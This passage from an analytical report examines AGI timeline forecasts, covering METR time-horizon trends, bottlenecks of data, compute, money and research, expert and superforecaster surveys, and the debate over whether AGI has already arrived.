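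By November the group judged the research speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change is surely real, since models improved a great deal in 2026. But the estimate's move from 17% of the prediction to well ahead of it in nine months also suggests that nobody has been able to measure the speed-up well.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the risk of very fast progress seriously but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In surveys, experts give much later dates for AGI.

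### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who treat the graph as a forecast of when AI will replace knowledge workers, and METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

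Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's.

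A constant gap only delays the forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 3 delays it by about 6 months and a factor of 33 by about 18. A growing gap would be much more serious, because the horizon for real work would then double more slowly. Naam reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. Redwood estimates that the smaller gap is not growing rapidly. Naam's comparison has the advantage of using data from actual work, but he compares that data with extrapolations rather than measured horizons, so some of the difference may come from the extrapolation. A few months of data also can't establish a long-term trend.

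METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on "research taste", or skill at deciding which experiments are worth running. In the typical simulation that fits METR's speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The test-design result is hard to reconcile with that estimate, although designing a useful test is a different task from choosing the next training experiment, where feedback comes sooner.

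### Data, power and money

If developers keep scaling up as the scaling law prescribes, they might run short of data. A hundred times Chinchilla's training text would be 140 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train on images and video, reuse text, or have models generate new examples. Generated examples work well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can discard the wrong answers. They work less well for tasks that need judgement, so a shortage of human text would most limit progress on those tasks, where models are already weakest.

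Supplies of power and chips should allow training runs to grow considerably larger. Another Epoch AI study of 2024, by Sevilla and colleagues, estimated that by 2030 companies could run a training job of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Money may be the tighter constraint. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost quadruples every year, a run five years later will cost more than $1 trillion.

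Forecasters reply that revenue is growing even faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and by early 2026 was growing at an annualized factor of 8. This growth can pay for more computing now, but it can't last long. At the early 2026 rate, $100 billion of revenue would become $51 trillion in three years, close to half of the world's current annual output.

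The forecasters also reply that better algorithms get more out of the same computers. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI 2027*, the scenario's supporters attribute about half of AI scaling since 2020 to such improvements, so AI researchers could keep making progress without new data centres. This seems right, though finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need computing power.

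None of these limits is likely to stop progress by the end of 2027, but they give more reason to doubt that present growth will continue into the 2030s. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, leaving aside any effect of automation. If AI doesn't automate research before that happens, the remaining progress could take much longer than today's trends imply.

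### Bottlenecks in research

Faster coding speeds up research only as far as the rest of the work allows. If a fraction f of a researcher's time goes on coding and AI makes coding s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/s].

If coding takes up half of researchers' time, making it ten times as fast makes their work 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant coding would only double their speed. This assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how they might shift their effort towards the tasks that AI speeds up. They could test more ideas in code, but this helps less if good ideas don't become more common.

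Computing power for experiments is another likely bottleneck. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing, so that pace = √(labour × computing). To make progress 1.7 times as fast without more computing power, AI would have to make researchers about 2.9 (1.7²) times as productive. This helps explain why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration in progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in productivity.

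The forecasters' best reply is that METR observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is significant evidence from people with unusual access. But a bottleneck of this kind becomes visible only after AI has sped up everything else, so not seeing one at a twofold speed-up is weak evidence that none will appear at a tenfold speed-up.

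### Abilities that the trend leaves out

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A trend in software is weak evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar trade from a few examples, as an apprentice does, or form a mathematical concept as useful as that of a group. Models may or may not get better at these things as their software skills improve.

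The forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first, and then to find whatever methods are still missing. They don't claim that current methods will close every gap directly.

The forecast therefore depends on whether AI can do research that leads to new methods, not only run experiments that people think of. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that it can. But when METR asked AI to devise new tests of AI systems, a task with nothing like a proof checker, it produced nothing METR's staff could use.

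## Expert surveys and the disagreement over dates

The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but most surveys of experts put AGI around the middle of the century. The surveys differ in who answered, when they answered and what counted as AGI.

For his 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI to name the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, and only two let him publish their answers under their own names: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. The average was 2099, but it describes hardly anyone's view, since 14 chose 2068 or later and the other four chose 2040 or earlier. Still, the estimates show how far off AGI seemed to many leading researchers two years before GPT-3.

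### Every task and every occupation

The largest surveys come from Katja Grace's group at AI Impacts, a research organisation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

The researchers asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. The table shows the years by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

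| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them in every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, or very shortly after it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey's instructions excluded deployment, so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored the instructions.

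Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the people dating "every task" had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people dating "every occupation" first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Answering those questions first probably made them take the word "every" more literally. If each of 200 occupations had an independent 99% chance of being automatable by a given year, the chance that all 200 would be automatable by then would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

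A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task in 2040, 17 years after the survey, and the second group's put it in 2057, 34 years after. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

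Respondents evidently don't have a precise date in mind. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is therefore better evidence than either date, because both surveys used the same wording. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The wider sample doesn't explain the shift, since respondents from the newly added venues had similar views to those from the original two.

Grace's respondents have not always been too cautious about particular tasks. In the newer surveys, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. But in 2023 they thought solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was more than ten years away. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the prize problems. A person guided that work, so it may not count as something AI did alone, but the prediction still looks much too late.

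Grace's group also ran a survey in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), she wrote that the results "should be out soon". But in early 2026 the review of the field still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2023 answers predate the reasoning models of late 2024.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in academia and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

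The question gives no date, so this figure doesn't show that AGI is far away, although people often cite it as evidence of that. A researcher who answered "very unlikely" might expect someone to invent the missing method within three years. "Current approaches" is also vague, because developers had only recently begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably based on answers from fewer than 475 people.

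Another AAAI result is more relevant to the dispute about abstraction. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as people. It isn't clear how to measure that share. For example, a language model that writes a program to test its theory of an ARC game is using symbols, but it learned to do so by statistical methods.

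The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly asks a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" for dates. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters finished a year of a US government forecasting tournament in the top 2% for accuracy. They know less about AI than the experts do, but Grace and her colleagues concede that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill.

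The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

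The condition matters because the median expert also gives a 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057, though combining medians this way is approximate. The panel was also predicting when it would agree that such a system existed, which could be some years after the system appears if the experts argue about whether it qualifies.

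Other surveys have reached people who already take a strong interest in AI forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who volunteered to forecast progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The next table compares the surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
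| Ford, 2018 | 18 prominent people in AI | AGI | 2099 (average) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 authors of AI papers | Better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 authors of AI papers | Better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| AAAI, published 2025 | Up to 475 people, mostly academics | AGI from scaling current approaches | No date |
| AI Futures Project's report, 2025 forecasts | Volunteers | Better at every cognitive task | 2030 |
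| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Better than strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Superforecasters | Same | 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than the experts in Grace's survey, even though their milestone was easier and they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The institute's definition excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a high price, whereas Grace's "every task" makes none of these allowances. The two groups probably had different views to begin with, and the wording may have added to the difference.

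One forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), criticises how the institute worded a different question, about scenarios for AI progress. It also cites an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Estimated dates for AGI are unlikely to vary that much with how the question is asked, but no single median deserves much trust by itself.

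The panel also expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts were probably too cautious about software, where models have improved fastest. The measurement is weaker evidence that they were too cautious about AGI, which by the institute's definition includes work such as negotiating and managing people.

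### What researchers think is missing

Individual researchers give reasons for their dates that surveys rarely capture. The table lists eight positions and the year in which each researcher stated theirs. Some of these positions are old, and the researchers may have revised them since.

| Researcher | What AI lacks | Proposed remedy | Date for AGI or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Common sense, reliable reasoning, abstract knowledge | Combine neural networks with explicit rules and knowledge | Quite possibly this century (2023) |
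| Grady Booch, software engineer | A design that joins the parts of a mind into a whole | New architectures, informed by the study of people | A few generations (2023) |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | A grasp of the physical world, lasting memory, planning | Networks that learn to predict how the world changes | Years, if not a decade (2024) |
| Rich Sutton, computer scientist | Goals, and learning from the results of its own actions | Agents that keep learning from experience | 50% by 2040 (talks in the 2010s) |
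| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | Generalisation as good as people's | A new training principle | 5 to 20 years (2025) |
| Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | Robust abstraction and analogy | Better tests and ideas from child psychology | None |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Continual learning, consistency, original hypotheses | More scale and perhaps one or two breakthroughs | About 50% by 2030 (2026) |
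| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Little that further scaling won't supply | More scale, with AI helping to build its successors | 2026 or 2027, or not much later (2026) |

Nearly everyone here thinks current methods are missing something, but they disagree about how different the remedy must be. Fortune (2025) reports LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI merely by making large language models bigger, but his alternative is also a neural network that learns by reducing a loss. One version hides part of a video and predicts a summary of the missing part instead of its pixels, so the network can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf. This is abstraction in the sense used here, and it is still statistical learning. Companies already use Sutton's preferred method, reinforcement learning, in training language models, though he wants agents to keep learning after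 their release.

Marcus and Booch object more sharply to statistical learning. In a conversation that Marcus published in early 2023, they agreed that language models were not close to AGI, that the mind is computable, and that machines lacked common sense and causal reasoning. Yet Marcus expected AGI within decades, while Booch expected it to take generations.

Booch said that people in computing had repeatedly thought they had found the right design for a mind, then discovered how much more there was to do. Researchers had mapped a worm's whole nervous system but could not build an artificial worm. He added that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to people.

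Marcus replied by comparing AI to molecular biology. Scientists made little progress while they thought genes were made of protein, but after Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, they worked out its structure, its code and a way of copying it in under 40 years. Marcus thought AI might also progress quickly once researchers abandoned the wrong approach. He argued that "if we need 7 discoveries, and find them once a decade", AGI would still arrive within 75 years.

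Molecular biology is a favourable example for Marcus, since he could have chosen a problem that scientists still haven't solved. Evolution is a poor guide in the other direction because it had no aim and had no records of earlier attempts to draw on. The two men also disagreed about timing partly because they defined the goal differently. Booch's "synthetic mind" includes consciousness and subjective experience, while Marcus wanted only flexible, reliable intelligence and said that sentience was unnecessary.

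Financial interests may also affect these forecasts. Fortune notes that predictions of early AGI help justify enormous spending on computers. Amodei and Hassabis lead companies that rely on this spending, and LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies to pursue the remedies they recommend. These interests are a reason to examine each person's arguments rather than count how many people hold each view.

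Amodei's date is the first that anyone can test. In 2024, he described the milestone as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work independently on tasks lasting days or weeks. Models have since proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance and reached a time horizon of about a work week on software tasks, but they fell short of the employee standard in Epoch AI's tests. Current models have therefore reached parts of Amodei's milestone but lack the breadth it requires.

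### The claim that AGI already exists

A few researchers think machines have already reached general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, make this argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that people apply it unfairly. Nobody expects one person to excel at everything, and people credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. Language models now perform at an expert level in many fields, so Chen and his colleagues think the same standard should apply to them. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational]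 General Intelligence is here*, describes their standard as breadth and depth, not perfection or universality.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. In principle, an enormous table could list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its answers there would have no intelligence. Such a table couldn't exist, because with 100 possible characters there are 10²⁰⁰ different messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the example still shows that behaviour and intelligence are different.

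He is right about the concept, but the size of the table matters when we judge real machines. A model that fits on a few computers cannot have stored an answer to every new game or theorem, so it must be computing many of its answers from something more general. This doesn't show that it thinks as people do, but a definition of AGI that concerns only what a system can do or learn doesn't require that.

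Several readers of Daily Nous objected that the definition of AGI used by Chen and colleagues shifts. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require a body, even though controlling a body is one of the things human minds do. Will Conner argues that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers to any question, would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. This seems right about intelligence in the ordinary sense but is less convincing for general intelligence, since much of a manager's or scientist's job is deciding what question to ask.

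Chen and colleagues also discuss sample efficiency, arguing that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who takes one. This is true of chess because the game stays the same, but a job whose demands change every year would suit the faster learner much better. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a system can do what people do better than it supports the claim that a system can learn what people learn.

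Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) reply at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that high test scores don't establish this, partly because developers can train models on similar questions. They also describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs were new to them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this doesn't imply abstraction. By this report's definition it probably does, at least in a simple form, since the birds had to ignore most differences between the pictures, although they couldn't use the category for anything else.

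Their comparison of how people and models judge news sources is more relevant. The models often gave the same rating as people, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin or contradictory, whereas people became less sure or withheld judgment. A system like that could match people on average but do badly in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

Later results have made some of their other evidence out of date. They say that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and that the models' mathematical successes mostly recombined existing techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because they were obscure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the week-long software tasks don't fit that description well, although the proof did draw heavily on existing theory. Their remark that models depend on people to formulate tasks and evaluate results is still largely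 true, as Epoch AI's tests suggest.

### Who changed their mind in 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks forecasters who have published several dates for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who have all done research for the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the collection who gave a new date gave an earlier one than before.

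The biggest changes in the forecasts came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among Lifland and colleagues, and he gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They now all think one will probably arrive in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups changed their forecasts mainly because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, rather than a new result about how machines form abstract categories.

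Duraisamy changed his emphasis for a different reason. On 31 December 2025 he drafted a sceptic's guide to AI for 2026, which he never published in full. By February he was praising the *Nature* comment and writing that the abilities of some recent models had amazed him.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its views much less. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the second survey closed on 11 May, months before METR's estimate and most of the year's mathematical results, so we don't know how much those would have changed the panel's ratings.

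In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey from November in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AAAI's survey, 70% had opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the results. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so comparing them doesn't measure a change of opinion. We also can't infer when a researcher expects AGI from their support for slowing down, since they might support it because of harms from systems that fall well short of AGI.

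### Why people who agree on the evidence give different dates

Much of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions of AGI. In a comment published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that AGI had arrived, while the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that April and May expected it in 2050. Both groups were judging much the same models, but Chen and colleagues were asking about broad competence, and the survey asked about outperforming strong professionals in every desk job. More information about the models would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

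People also differ over whether AGI has to abstract as humans do. Someone who, like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, treats the underlying process as part of general intelligence won't accept a system that gives the right answers through an unfamiliar process, while someone who cares only about results will accept it once it makes few enough mistakes. They can agree on every finding about shape, texture, word associations and ARC puzzles and still disagree about how often the unfamiliar process would fail in new situations, though experiments can test that.

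If current methods aren't enough, the date of AGI depends on how many discoveries are missing and how fast people or machines make them. Suppose two researchers agree on what present-day models can and can't do, that AI needs three more discoveries, and that the field used to make such a discovery every eight years. One expects that pace to continue, so AGI is 24 years away and arrives in 2050. The other accepts METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed, and expects each discovery to double the speed again. The three discoveries then take 4, 2 and 1 years, and AGI arrives in 2033. If the first researcher also thinks AGI must do physical work, and allows another 15 years for robots to catch up, their dates are 32 years apart.

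The weight people give to trends matters for the same reason. Lifland expects AI to speed up its own development, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI will take several decades. Erdil accepts that benchmark scores will keep rising quickly, but he doubts that this will soon lead to the automation of most work, or that AI researchers could make very fast progress without much more computing power for their experiments.

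Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups expected similar scores, so even perfect information about the next year's benchmarks would have left most of their disagreement over dates unresolved.

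Individual experts are also very unsure of their own dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert on the panel had the same median date, a typical one would still give substantial probability to dates decades apart.
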